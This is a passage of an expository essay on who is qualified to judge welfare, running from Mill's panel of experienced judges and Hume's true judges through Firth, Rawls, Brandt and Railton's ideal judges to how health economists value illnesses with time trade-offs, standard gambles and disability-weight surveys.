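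Followers of Bentham compare pleasures by intensity and duration but reject Mill's comparisons of quality. The argument challenges them because they too rely on the testimony of experienced people. They could reply that such people are more reliable about how strong a feeling was than about how much it was worth.

Gibbs compares the judges to people asked which lecture hall in a university has the most seats. Only someone who knows all the halls can give a useful answer. We can check that answer by counting the seats, but we can't check judgments about pleasures this way. Gibbs also thinks that Mill could treat experience as the best evidence but not the only evidence. For example, doctors are entitled to an opinion about the pain of cancer, and a person who considers toothache the worst pain should reconsider if people with wider experience disagree.

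### Whether the vote reveals quality or creates it

Mill offered the test to explain what he meant by a difference of quality, or "what makes one pleasure more valuable than another". Taken literally, this means that a pleasure is better because the judges prefer it. Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism* (2016), names the philosopher Elijah Millgram as an interpreter who takes this reading seriously. Saunders, like Crisp and Gibbs, thinks the preference is evidence of a quality that the pleasure already has.

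Crisp bases his case on Mill's comparison with intensity. Sufferers call a toothache severe because it is severe, and its severity doesn't depend on what they say. Mill thought the same judges decide questions of both intensity and quality, so they are presumably detecting something in both cases.

Gibbs objects that, if the panel's verdict made one pleasure better, a judge could discover the quality of her own pleasures only by asking how the panel had voted, like a citizen who has to learn the result of an election before deciding how to vote. This objection works if the judges are asked which pleasure is better, because they then need something to judge. It is weaker if they are only expressing a preference, since voters in a real election choose the candidate they like, and their votes together make someone the winner. Crisp's argument is therefore better.

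Suppose a panel of eleven prefers poetry to card games by six votes to five. On the evidential reading, the vote slightly supports poetry, and the five may be right. It supports poetry even less if we learn that the six had the same inspiring teacher. On the constitutive reading, the vote makes poetry the better pleasure, so the teacher is irrelevant. But if two of the six died, card games would become the better pleasure by five votes to four, although nothing about poetry or card games had changed. A defender could avoid this by counting every qualified judge, living, dead or merely possible, but nobody could hold such a vote.

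On the evidential reading, the majority can be wrong, so we need a reason to treat its verdict as final. Crisp answers that it is reasonable to follow the majority because it is more likely to be right than the minority. Saunders (2010), in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, similarly assumes that Condorcet's theorem about majority votes applies, because the judges are competent by hypothesis. But Mill's judges are competent mostly because they have enjoyed both things, which does not guarantee that each judge will compare them correctly more often than not, or that the judges will make different mistakes.

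### Whether any amount of the lower pleasure is enough

Crisp imagines an angel offering a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster, which has only faint pleasures but can last as long as one likes. Suppose Haydn's life contains H units of pleasure and each year as an oyster contains a tiny amount, e. If only total pleasure matters, the oyster's life is better once it lasts longer than H/e years, which is a million years if H is a million and e is one.

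Mill can avoid this result if no amount of the oyster's pleasure is worth as much as one of Haydn's pleasures. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, Beaumont (2021) defines the lexical reading as the claim that the smallest quantity of a higher pleasure is worth more than any finite quantity of a lower one. An 1854 entry in Mill's diary supports this reading: "less of a higher kind is preferable to more of a lower".

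The published passage is more cautious, since it mentions only the quantity of pleasure that the judges' nature is capable of. Beaumont concludes that the passage alone supports the weaker claim that the smallest amount of the higher pleasure outweighs all of the lower pleasure one person could have in a lifetime. That claim would leave open whether Haydn's life is better than a million years as an oyster.

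Saunders thinks Mill was not committed even to that. Mill said what would follow if judges refused to exchange a pleasure for any amount of another, but this does not imply that they would refuse in every comparison between a better pleasure and a worse one. In Saunders's analogy, someone who always wants more wine, other things being equal, may still choose 125 ml of one wine over 250 ml of another. If the value of a glass is its quality multiplied by its quantity, this choice shows that he rates the first wine's quality at more than twice the second's, but he might still prefer a whole case of the second to a glass of the first.

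If quality and quantity trade off, judges who prefer one hour of poetry to two hours of cards give us evidence about those amounts but not about twenty hours of cards. To support a lexical ranking, they would have to say that no amount of cards could outweigh the poetry, although they have experienced only limited amounts of either. Their answer would then be partly a prediction, and having tried both pleasures helps them much less with that than with comparing amounts they have experienced. The same problem affects the weaker claim about a whole lifetime of the lower pleasure.

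The lexical reading also has strange implications. Crisp observes that a person who followed it would read philosophy for as long as she could properly enjoy it, and have a gin and tonic only when she was too tired to go on. He thinks it quite rational to give up a Jane Austen novel for a huge and varied amount of lower pleasure. Gibbs describes someone who enjoys dinners with brilliant talk and mediocre food more than dinners with superb cooks who are dull company. He would probably not give up the second kind, even if he could go to the first as often as he liked.

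Beaumont suggests that Mill was ranking whole ways of living, which Mill called "modes of existence", rather than individual activities. Reading and eating dessert are both part of an ordinary human life, and the best life may well include plenty of dessert. The strong claim would apply only to comparisons between a human life and one without human capacities. This reading makes Mill's ranking more plausible but the judges' task harder, since nobody has lived two whole lives.

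### What a preference shows about pleasure

People who can enjoy both kinds of pleasure often choose the lower one. A woman who loves novels may spend most evenings watching videos on her phone. Mill replied that people often choose the nearer good from weakness of character, although they know it is the lesser one, just as they pursue indulgences that damage their health. Others start out with noble tastes and give them up. Mill believed that these people had first lost their capacity for higher pleasures, and he compared that capacity to a tender plant that dies from neglect.

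There is some truth in both replies, but together they let us dismiss any contrary evidence. If everyone who prefers novels is competent and everyone who prefers videos is either weak or no longer competent, novels will win the vote however many people prefer videos. To avoid this, we would have to test competence before asking about preferences, perhaps by checking whether the woman still enjoys a novel when someone gives her one. We could also ask for her considered preference on a calm morning instead of inferring it from what she does at night.

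Even then, choosing the lower pleasure need not be a weakness. Gibbs points out that a very hungry person reasonably prefers a good meal to a novel, and that few people enjoy hearing their favourite symphony for the tenth time in a day. Mill can reply that the test compares the two pleasures in equally favourable conditions. This makes the judges' verdict more reasonable but less useful as advice, because people usually choose when they are hungry, tired or bored.

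Judges may also prefer something for reasons unrelated to how pleasant it is. Mill excluded moral obligation but listed other motives himself, including pride, love of liberty and, above all, a sense of dignity. A professor might refuse to become a contented fool because he finds the idea humiliating, however pleasant that life would feel. *Books before Chocolate* (Schaupp 2013) discusses Elizabeth Anderson's reading of Mill, on which people rank some pleasures higher because they judge them more dignified, and that is not a judgment about pleasure.

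Mill answered that dignity is an essential part of happiness for anyone with a strong sense of it. The professor's dignity does affect his pleasure, because he would be unhappy if he felt degraded. But a fool who does not know what he has lost will not feel degraded, so Mill's answer does not explain why becoming one would make the professor's life less pleasant. Crisp suggests on Mill's behalf that the nobility of an experience can make it more enjoyable. He then asks why nobility could not be good for a person in its own right. Accepting that it could would mean abandoning hedonism. Even if the panel's verdict is poor evidence about pleasure, it might still be good evidence about welfare on a desire theory or an objective list theory.

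Schaupp argues that Mill treated the superiority of higher pleasures as an empirical question but offered inconclusive evidence for it. Most people might refuse to give up books for any amount of chocolate, but most of them would probably also refuse to trade a life of books and chocolate for a completely pleasurable life of just reading. Gibbs similarly imagines an offer to spend twelve months as a disembodied spirit, free to think but without sensations, emotions or the physical presence of friends. Few people would accept. If refusing to give up one kind of pleasure proved it superior to the other, mental and bodily pleasures would each be superior to the other. The refusals may instead show that people want some of both.

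Saunders replies that Mill's critics already believed that people prefer higher pleasures, so Mill was trying to show only that a utilitarian could believe it too. Saunders adds that the proper test compares one pleasure with another, not one pleasure with a mixture of both. He admits, however, that Mill did not specify the alternatives carefully, and that Mill's examples of fools and animals do involve a loss of variety.

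This is a good defence of Mill against the critics he had in mind, but it does not help someone using a panel to find out which pleasures are better, since that person can't assume the answer. Mill called the judges' preference "an unquestionable fact", but he did not report asking any judges.

### Whether anyone knows both sides

Acquiring one taste can weaken another. Alan Ryan, whom both Crisp and Gibbs quote, wrote that a philosopher who is only a "half-hearted sensualist" can't estimate the attractions of debauchery, any more than a sensualist flicking through Hume can estimate those of philosophy. Mill worried that neglect kills a taste for poetry, but he didn't describe how years of musical training might spoil someone's enjoyment of a simple pop song. His requirement that judges be equally susceptible to both pleasures excludes such a musician in principle, but she may not realise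 she has lost anything and may think the song was never much good. Mill's panel is therefore vulnerable to a version of Sidgwick's dilemma, that the people best able to describe pleasures tend to have unusual ones.

Crisp replies that the problem does not affect everyone, because many philosophers he knows are also good at enjoying physical pleasures. A few such people could form a panel if we could identify them without relying on their own word.

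Gibbs replies instead that people can judge a way of life without having lived it. Karl Marx could see that English factory workers were miserable without becoming one. Socrates knew the pleasures of food and drink firsthand, and he knew people who lived for them. This seems right, but it weakens Mill's claim that only the experienced are competent judges, because Socrates' indulgent friends could also learn something about philosophy by watching him.

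The difficulty is greatest in comparing a human's life with a pig's. Crisp concedes that no judge has lived a pig's life, but answers that humans eat, drink, sleep, play and have sex, so we have a better idea of a pig's life than the pig has of ours. But we may know more than the pig and still know very little. Beaumont's reading adds to the problem, because it suggests that Socrates's pleasure in a dessert depends on his human way of living. If so, he may learn little from it about how the same dessert tastes to a pig. The comparison with an ignorant person is easier, since every educated adult was once a child who knew very little. Many remember that time fondly but wouldn't go back to it permanently.

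### Who reaches the panel

Mill thought that most young people lose their capacity for higher pleasures if their work and company don't exercise it, and that they often lack the time or opportunity to indulge intellectual tastes. His judges will therefore tend to be people with leisure, education and friends like themselves. Crisp responds to the charge of élitism that an unpalatable view may still be true, and that Mill did not want to force poetry on anyone who would not enjoy it. This answers the charge but leaves a doubt about Mill's evidence. If all the judges learned to admire poetry at similar schools, their agreement may reflect their schooling as well as the quality of the poems. Agreement among judges with more varied backgrounds would be better evidence, and Mill could welcome such a panel.

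Requiring experience of both alternatives can also distort a panel in less obvious ways. Schaupp mentions that some deaf people see deafness and sign language as part of a culture that could be preferable to hearing. She thinks Mill would reject this claim because, on his view, only people who have experienced both can decide. But this rule also disqualifies everyone who has always been able to hear. The remaining judges have moved from one condition to the other, and many will have lost their hearing as adults, without having grown up using sign language. Their experience of deafness may be quite unlike that of someone who has signed since childhood.

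Suppose we want to know whether playing the piano is a better pleasure than watching television, and that learning to play well takes ten years. Nearly everyone has watched television, so the judges will be people who have learned to play well. A thousand adults start lessons. If they all continued for ten years, 300 would enjoy playing more than television and 700 would not. People who enjoy playing are more likely to continue, so after ten years 240 of the 300 are still playing, but only 70 of the 700.

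The qualified panel then has 310 members, and 240 of them, or 77 per cent, prefer the piano. Every judge has reported her preference accurately. But only 30 per cent of the people who started would have preferred the piano if they had all continued. The figures differ because most people who did not like playing stopped before they qualified.

Adding the 690 people who gave up would not fully solve the problem. If they all preferred television, the vote for the piano would fall to 24 per cent, which is slightly too low, because 60 of them would have come to love playing if they had persisted. Mill would exclude them all, since they never learned to enjoy the piano fully. He could also say that he was asking which pleasure is better for people who can enjoy both, not whether a typical beginner should take lessons. The 30 per cent who would have preferred the piano if everyone had persisted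 is the wrong standard for his question, because some of the other 700 might never have been able to enjoy it.

But the same selection would favour almost any demanding hobby. If a thousand people started collecting old bus tickets and gave up at the same rates, 77 per cent of the experienced collectors would prefer collecting to television, yet few people would conclude that collecting bus tickets is a higher pleasure. Gibbs worries more generally that Mill's appeal to experience may show only that people who choose a way of life and get used to it do not want to exchange it for another. The pianists also have a motive to believe that their ten years of practice were worth it, and they may watch television mainly when they are too tired to play.

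A fairer test would choose people at random and make them all practise the piano for ten years, whether they liked it or not. But people forced to practise might never enjoy the piano, because, as Crisp notes, coercion can remove the possibility of enjoyment.

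## Judges made ideal by information and impartiality

Mill's judges qualify by having enjoyed both alternatives, but experienced people can still be hurried, biased or wrong about what will follow from a choice. Several philosophers have therefore described better conditions for judging and given weight to the verdicts people would reach under them. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton were writing about welfare, and asked what is good for a particular person, but David Hume's judges assess poems and speeches, and Roderick Firth's and John Rawls's decide moral questions.

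### Hume's true judges

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), tried to reconcile two popular opinions. One is that nobody can be wrong about beauty, because a reader's pleasure in a poem doesn't represent anything outside the reader's mind. The other is that some preferences are ridiculous. Hume compared rating the minor poet John Ogilby as highly as Milton to calling a molehill as high as Tenerife.

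Hume's solution was that human minds are similar enough for some qualities to please nearly everyone, provided nothing interferes. A reader who is distracted or jealous of the author can't trust his response to a poem, just as a man with a fever can't trust his palate. Hume compared beauty to colour, because we mean by an object's true colour the one it appears to have in daylight to a healthy eye.

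Hume illustrated good taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men tasted wine from a cask and called it good, except that one noticed a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laughed at both until someone emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong. A majority vote among everyone present would have rejected both observations.

Hume's true judge has good sense, delicate perception, practice in the art, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. Each trait prevents a particular mistake. Comparison matters because someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire a crude painting. Practice matters because a first reading involves a "flutter or hurry of thought" that a second reading can correct. To be free from prejudice, a critic of an ancient speech must imagine himself among its original audience. Hume thought few people had all five traits,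 and that the "joint verdict" of those few was the true standard of taste.

It isn't clear whether the judges' verdict is evidence of beauty or makes things beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes that Hume's old-fashioned vocabulary invites conflicting readings. The leather was in the wine before anyone tasted it, which suggests that good judges detect something. But Hume also wrote that beauty belongs entirely to feeling. Perhaps the judges' pleasure both makes a poem beautiful and is evidence that the poem has qualities that would please other people in good condition.

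Even if Hume was right about beauty, his judges may be poor guides to welfare. Someone with little practice might enjoy a simple ballad far more than *Paradise Lost*. Hume partly answers this by saying that many people with a faint sense of beauty can enjoy a fine passage once somebody points it out. The critics' verdict would then be evidence of what readers could come to enjoy, though not of how much effort it would take.

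Hume saw that his account might be circular, since we seem to need good taste to recognise people who have it. He replied that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which we can settle with evidence. This works well for some traits, since we can find out how many plays a critic has seen and whether she is a friend of the playwright. Delicacy is harder to establish, because Hume thought the best test for it was the models and principles that nations and ages have agreed on. A critic unmoved by Homer would presumably fail that test, and the admiration of the critics who passed would then prove very little about Homer. The circularity matters less when judges are tested on undisputed works and then assess new ones, but the test still favours people with conventional taste.

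### An observer who knows everything

Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) replaced Hume's critics with an imaginary person. On Firth's theory, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to an encyclopedia article on the website of EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows every non-moral fact and is "omnipercipient", meaning he can vividly imagine anything anyone perceives. He is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal.

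When a landlord evicts a tenant, Firth's ideal observer knows the non-moral facts, such as where the tenant will sleep, what the landlord needs the money for and how each of them feels. He doesn't start out knowing whether the eviction is wrong. If he did, Firth's account would be circular, because it would explain wrongness by means of someone who already recognises it. In this theory, the observer's verdict makes the eviction right or wrong, but the theory doesn't say what makes the tenant's life go well or badly.

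Critics object that we can try to be impartial but can hardly imagine knowing everything, let alone predict how we would react if we did. A defender can answer that Firth was explaining what moral truth is, not offering a method for finding it, and that people can still come closer to the ideal observer by learning more. But learning only some of the missing facts may not help. A juror who learns that the defendant has an earlier conviction, but not that a court overturned it, is probably further from the right verdict than before.

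### Competence defined before the verdict

*Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951) describes judges who could actually exist. A competent moral judge needs no more than normal intelligence. He knows what an average intelligent person knows about the world, and he knows the facts of the case he is judging. He is reasonable, meaning that he follows evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to change his mind and tries to allow for his own biases. He also has sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, from his own life or through imagination.

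Rawls left the judge's verdicts and the principles he accepts out of this definition. He wanted to argue that a moral principle is reasonable partly because competent judges' decisions agree with it. If judges had to accept the principle to count as competent, their agreement would not support it. He also objected to ideologies that make membership of a race or class the test of competence, since such membership has no known connection with gaining knowledge.

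The rule is easy to break. The qualification test for the ETHICS pleasantness task, for example, marked workers right or wrong on which outcomes were more pleasant. This hardly matters if the test only removes people who aren't paying attention, but a test with disputed answers would select workers who share the researchers' views.

Rawls counted a competent judge's verdict only if it met certain conditions, and he called the verdicts that did considered judgments. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, must have inquired into the facts and heard all sides, and must feel certain. The case must be a real conflict, preferably an ordinary one, and he must decide it without consciously applying an ethical theory. Other competent judges must decide similar cases the same way. If a third decided one way, a third decided the other way and a third didn't know, Rawls discarded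 all their verdicts, because he saw no reason to trust a judgment that competent people dispute.

Rawls's next step was to look for principles that would reproduce the considered judgments case by case. He expected individual leanings to cancel out across many judges and cases. His filter removes disagreement much as the filters in the pleasantness datasets do. But he also required that, when the principles were later applied to disputed questions such as punishment, nearly all competent judges accept the answers after open discussion.

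In Rawls's procedure, the judges' verdicts are evidence, but they can be wrong. People sometimes blame a man for a trait he would have had whatever he chose. When reminded of the principle that this is unfair, many withdraw the blame, and Rawls trusted the principle over the original judgment. O'Neil's *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* (1976) uses the role of consensus to defend Rawls against R. M. Hare's charge that he relied on intuition. Alican's *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics* (2017) argues that Rawls's results were more doctrinaire than his method should have allowed. The definition of a competent judge isn't entirely neutral either, since someone who settles factual questions by scripture would fail the test of reasonableness. Rawls could answer that following evidence helps people in every other kind of inquiry.

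Rawls's judges decide whose interests should prevail, which is a question of justice. But to do so, they have to make judgments close to judgments about welfare. For example, a judge who dislikes dogs can't use his own preferences to measure how much a dog matters to a lonely tenant whose landlord wants it gone. He has to imagine the tenant's interest as if it were his own.

### The advice of a fully informed self

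Brandt and Railton developed full-information versions of the desire theory, in which what someone would want if she were fully informed determines what is good for her.

Brandt defined a good thing as one that it is rational to desire, and a rational desire as one that would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes this as a procedure in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures every piece of information that could change her desires. The information comes from the accepted science of her day, other publicly available evidence and the principles of logic. Nobody may try to influence her with value judgments. A smoker would picture diseased lungs again and again, and if she still wanted to smoke, the desire would be rational.

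Railton's version, as quoted in Metapsychology's review of his essay collection *Facts, Values, and Norms*, involves two selves. We give an actual person, A, full information about himself and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, which turns him into A+. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want. According to *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025), Railton holds that natural facts make the answer true, independently of anyone's opinions. A and everyone he knows can therefore be mistaken about what is good for him.

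Asking what A+ wants *for A* avoids a mistake in simpler accounts, because A+ and A have different needs. Suppose A is lost in a strange town. A+ knows every street and doesn't need a map, so an account that looked only at what A+ wants for himself would imply that a map wouldn't help A. But A+ knows that A is lost and would want A to want a map.

In both accounts, the judge's verdict helps make something good. David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks this should insist that the judge be in better conditions. *Against utilitarianism*, a post by the writer Gwern on the forum LessWrong, quotes his comparison with a watch. We check a watch's battery because we want the watch to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if our desires make things good for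 us, it seems strange to correct those desires first.

The best reply is that information ensures that a desire is for the right thing. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines. If she knew what this marriage would be like and still wanted it, her desire would at least be for the marriage she would actually have. The reply justifies giving her the facts about her options, but not necessarily every other fact.

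### Whether one mind can compare two lives

A+, the informed version of A, has to know what it would be like to live each life open to A. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. For example, a woman might be choosing between life as a diplomat and life in the village where she was born. Her informed self can't learn how each life feels from facts about salaries and neighbours, so that self apparently has to live both. Gwern's post summarises the two ways of doing this that Sobel considered.

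On the serial model, the informed self lives one life and then the other, remembering the first. But a villager who remembers twenty years as a diplomat doesn't experience village life the way someone who never left does. On the amnesia model, the informed self forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. She then remembers finding the village dull when she was a diplomat, and finding ambition silly when she was a villager. She can't tell from the memories which of these opinions to trust. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's conclusion that the limitations full information removes are part of what enables us to value things as we do.

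Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reached a similar result about what she called the Ideal Advisor. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, explains it by comparing a choice of ice cream with a choice between ways of life. Choosing peach over liquorice doesn't change anyone's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity means deciding which feelings to develop and which to suppress. Fully appreciating either life requires already being a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that no stable personality would be left to prefer one.

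Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Anton Tupa, whose 2006 thesis Gwern discusses, doubted that knowing what something is like matters much to evaluating it, and thought that a judge could assess a life from facts about it, without reliving it. That seems too strong for choosing between two kinds of music, but more plausible for choosing between health and chronic pain.

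Gwern replies that the argument assumes an ideal judge who never errs. Stephen Campbell, in another 2006 thesis, proposed comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is accurate without being precise, much as people rank flavours of ice cream. This is reasonable if the judge's verdict is evidence. It is harder to apply to a constitutive account, because then there is no independent fact for a rough verdict to approximate. Defenders of such an account would do better to follow one of Gwern's commenters and accept that some lives are incomparable, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. But the account may then not settle people's biggest choices, since those tend to involve the most different lives.

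A less demanding standard of information would also help. Murphy suggested that a theory with such a standard might escape these criticisms, and Norlin thought Rosati might accept an account based on everything the person is capable of knowing. Brandt's account already limits the information to what is publicly available. But Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objected that relying on the science of the day makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives. A family that papered its walls with arsenic green before anyone knew the danger would still have wanted the wallpaper after Brandt's procedure, even though it was poisoning them.

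### Whether the advice still belongs to the person

Much of the appeal of these accounts is that they tie a person's good to her own concerns. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to her own. Loeb found this link attractive because it explains why people care about their own good at all.

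Rosati argued that a person may have no reason to follow the advice of her fully informed self, because becoming fully informed can change what that self cares about. Norlin's review describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her fully informed self must be able to empathise, and may therefore want her to stop. The woman herself has no empathy and doesn't care. Rosati saw no more reason for her to follow the advice than for someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to have it.

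Railton's question does not avoid this objection. It allows for the different situations of A and A+, but A+ still bases his advice on what he himself cares about. Sobel even suggested that the informed self might find the actual self so pathetic that he would wish him dead. We could reduce this danger by asking A+ what he would want if he were about to become A again. He would then have a stake in the answer, though he might still want things that A does not care about.

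The chocolate pie may also be the wrong comparison, because someone who hates chocolate would dislike the pie when it arrived, whereas the tactless woman might be glad to have kept her friends. Norlin considers it an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted for them. Rosati makes a related argument, that the account identifies a person with her current motives and so can't handle questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by treating a person's ideals as part of her motives. Advice from a kinder self then isn't alien to the tactless woman if she would like to be kinder, but the objection stands if she has no such ideal.

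### When ideal judges disagree

Hume expected most disagreement to disappear once judges had the five traits, but thought some blameless disagreement would remain. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and people also respond more warmly to characters whose customs resemble their own. No standard can settle these differences, because neither side has made a mistake.

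Such differences are a bigger problem for some theories than for others. Rawls could set aside the cases on which competent judges disagreed and still look for principles in the rest. Firth's definition refers to how *any* ideal observer would react, so if two of them reacted differently to the landlord's eviction, it would be neither wrong nor right in his sense. Railton's theory is unharmed if different people's informed selves disagree, because each judges only one person's good. My informed self may want me to live in a village, and yours may want you to be a diplomat.

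Even one person's preferences can conflict, depending on which life he leads. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who would prefer being single if he married and would prefer being married if he stayed single. Telling him this doesn't settle which preference counts. An informed version of him might settle it by preferring one life more firmly, but that preference may depend on which life he imagined first.

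### What a real panel could approximate

Suppose a housing association can build flats beside a noisy railway station or in a quiet suburb an hour away by bus, and wants to know which would be better for its tenants. It could meet many of Rawls's conditions by choosing panel members who have nothing to gain and keeping their votes secret so that nobody can punish them. The members could study noise measurements and timetables, question tenants who have lived in both kinds of place, and spend several nights in each. After a few weeks of discussion, they could vote, think it over and vote again, which would remove some of the haste that Hume worried about. A second panel with the same information would show whether the verdict was stable.

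Some of the conditions conflict. The tenants know most about living there, but Rawls would exclude them as judges because they have a stake in the decision, so the panel has to learn from their testimony. Discussion brings out facts that only one member knew, but it also lets a confident speaker sway the others. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had never met. It is also hard to select panel members for sympathetic imagination, because no one can check it as easily as a financial interest.

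Even with more time, the panel would not become A+, because its members can imagine being a night-shift nurse or a deaf pensioner but can't know what it is like to live either life. They would also learn little from a week by the railway about living there for ten years. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) answers the objection that nobody can feasibly reconstruct a person's informed preferences, but grants that such theories may still face significant practical challenges.

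The panel also gives one verdict, whereas Railton's account might give hundreds, one for each tenant. The nurse might be better off beside the station because it saves her two hours' travel a day, and someone who sleeps badly might be better off in the suburb. If the panel splits, the association could ask it about each kind of tenant separately, in case its members had different tenants in mind. It could also ask the tenants themselves after they have lived in the flats for a year, but that would be too late to change where the flats are built.

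## The person concerned, patients and the general public

The housing association could ask each tenant which flat would be better for her instead of convening a panel. Many people would try this first, because they believe each person is the best judge of her own welfare.

A tenant who says that the trains give her headaches is reporting something she feels, which her neighbours can only infer from what she says and does. She also knows what she is trying to do with her life. A panel might count an hour on the bus as a drawback, not knowing that she does all her reading there. The reference article *Paternalism* attributes to Mill the further claim that each person cares most about her own interests. For example, the tenant has more reason than a housing official to care whether her flat suits her, because she has to live in it.

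People who overrule others for their own good have also made terrible mistakes. In 1880, an international congress of teachers of the deaf, nearly all of whom could hear, voted in Milan to teach deaf children through speech rather than signs. Many schools then banned sign language for generations, over the objections of deaf people. In 2010, a later congress expressed regret for the vote. Individuals aren't always right either, and seat-belt laws have saved many people who didn't want to wear a belt. But cases like Milan are a reason to demand strong evidence before overruling someone about her own life.

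Santa Clara University's *for your own good* gives another of Mill's reasons for leaving people alone, which is that they learn to choose well only by practising. This supports letting people decide even when they decide badly, so it gives their verdicts authority but is not evidence that those verdicts are accurate. Sládeček's *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?* (2024) makes a more limited claim about accuracy, that a person's own judgment is decisive in particular situations but not in all. It defends this claim against the philosopher Jonathan Quong, who finds the usual argument inadequate.

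A person's judgment is least reliable when she has to remember a feeling or compare her life with one she hasn't led. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) collects objections of this kind from 82 articles on valuing illness. People who look back on an experience give too much weight to its worst moment and its end. Their memories of past health also match their present health more closely than the health they reported at the time. Someone who has been ill for years may forget what full health was like or what it would let her do. People can also adapt to conditions they should never have had to accept, like a slave who has come to prefer slavery to freedom.

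These problems give little reason to doubt a tenant who says her head hurts now. There is more reason to doubt her if she says she is as well off as she would have been without the headaches. Mill's requirement that judges have experienced both alternatives would often disqualify people from judging even their own lives. Health economists have argued about these problems at length because they have to decide whose judgments to use when they assign a number to how bad an illness is.

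### How an illness gets a number

Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. They multiply each year of life by a value for the person's health, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. Ten years at 0.7 count as 7 QALYs.

The patient usually describes her health on a questionnaire, and other people's judgments determine its value. The EQ-5D-5L, for example, asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, with five possible answers for each. The answers can describe 3,125 health states, and a formula called a value set assigns each state a number.

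In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks how many years of life someone would give up to avoid a health state. Suppose Maya imagines living for ten years with moderate pain and some trouble walking, and then dying. She would rather have nine years in full health, but she would choose the ten years with pain over five healthy ones. The interviewer varies the number of healthy years until Maya finds the two options equally good, which happens at seven. If a healthy year has a value of 1 and a year in the painful state has a value of v, then 10 × v = 7 × 1, so v is 0.7.

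Some states seem worse than being dead, so people would prefer no years at all to ten years in them. Interviewers can then add ten healthy years before the illness and ask how many healthy years alone would be just as good. If the answer is x, the state's value v is given by 10 + 10v = x. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) gives the worst possible state a value of −0.567, which corresponds to an answer of about 4.3 years. Someone who gave that answer would give up more than half of her ten healthy years to avoid the ten years of illness that followed.

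That value set comes from interviews with 1,200 adults, chosen to represent the UK population. Each person valued ten states, and the researchers dropped answers that people said they would reconsider. The interviews covered only 102 states, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the values of the others.

The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. Maya chooses between living in the painful state for certain and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills her immediately. If she is indifferent between the two when p is 0.7, the value of the state is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.7.

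The two methods can give different values for the same person, because neither measures only how bad the illness is. Maya might give up three years at the end of her life but refuse a 30 per cent risk of dying today, so the same pain would look milder in the gamble. If she has a young daughter, she may refuse to give up any years until the girl has grown up, and her answer would then depend more on her daughter than on how bad the pain is.

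Pairwise comparison doesn't ask people to weigh time or risk, and people with little schooling can do it easily. The largest such surveys are part of the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares how much health people lose to different diseases and injuries.

### Asking the world who is healthier

The study needs a disability weight for every condition, from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for a loss as bad as death. At a weight of 0.05, twenty years with a condition count as much as one year of life lost. The weights published in 1996 came from a small group of health professionals, and critics objected that the weights should reflect what society at large thinks. Salomon, Vos and colleagues replaced them with weights based on the public's judgments in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012).

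They surveyed households in five countries and posted a questionnaire online, which people in 167 countries answered.

| Survey | Respondents | With higher education |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh (one rural subdistrict) | 2,610 | 4% |
| Indonesia (three provinces) | 2,430 | 35% |
| Peru (Lima) | 2,926 | 41% |
| Tanzania (Pemba Island) | 2,613 | 1% |
| United States (by telephone) | 3,323 | 62% |
| Online | 16,328 | 93% |

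Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people, each with a different health problem, and said which person was healthier. In the household surveys, each respondent judged 15 pairs drawn at random from 108 conditions. The online survey helped extend the list to 220. The researchers used a model much like Bradley–Terry to turn 379,492 answers into scores.

Such scores have no natural zero, so the researchers needed another question to place them between full health and death. In one version of the online survey, they asked people to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness. If someone thinks preventing 5,000 lifelong cases of an illness is as good as preventing 1,000 deaths, her answer implies a weight of 0.2. In *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016) tried the simpler solution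 of including "full health" and "being dead" among the conditions that people compared.

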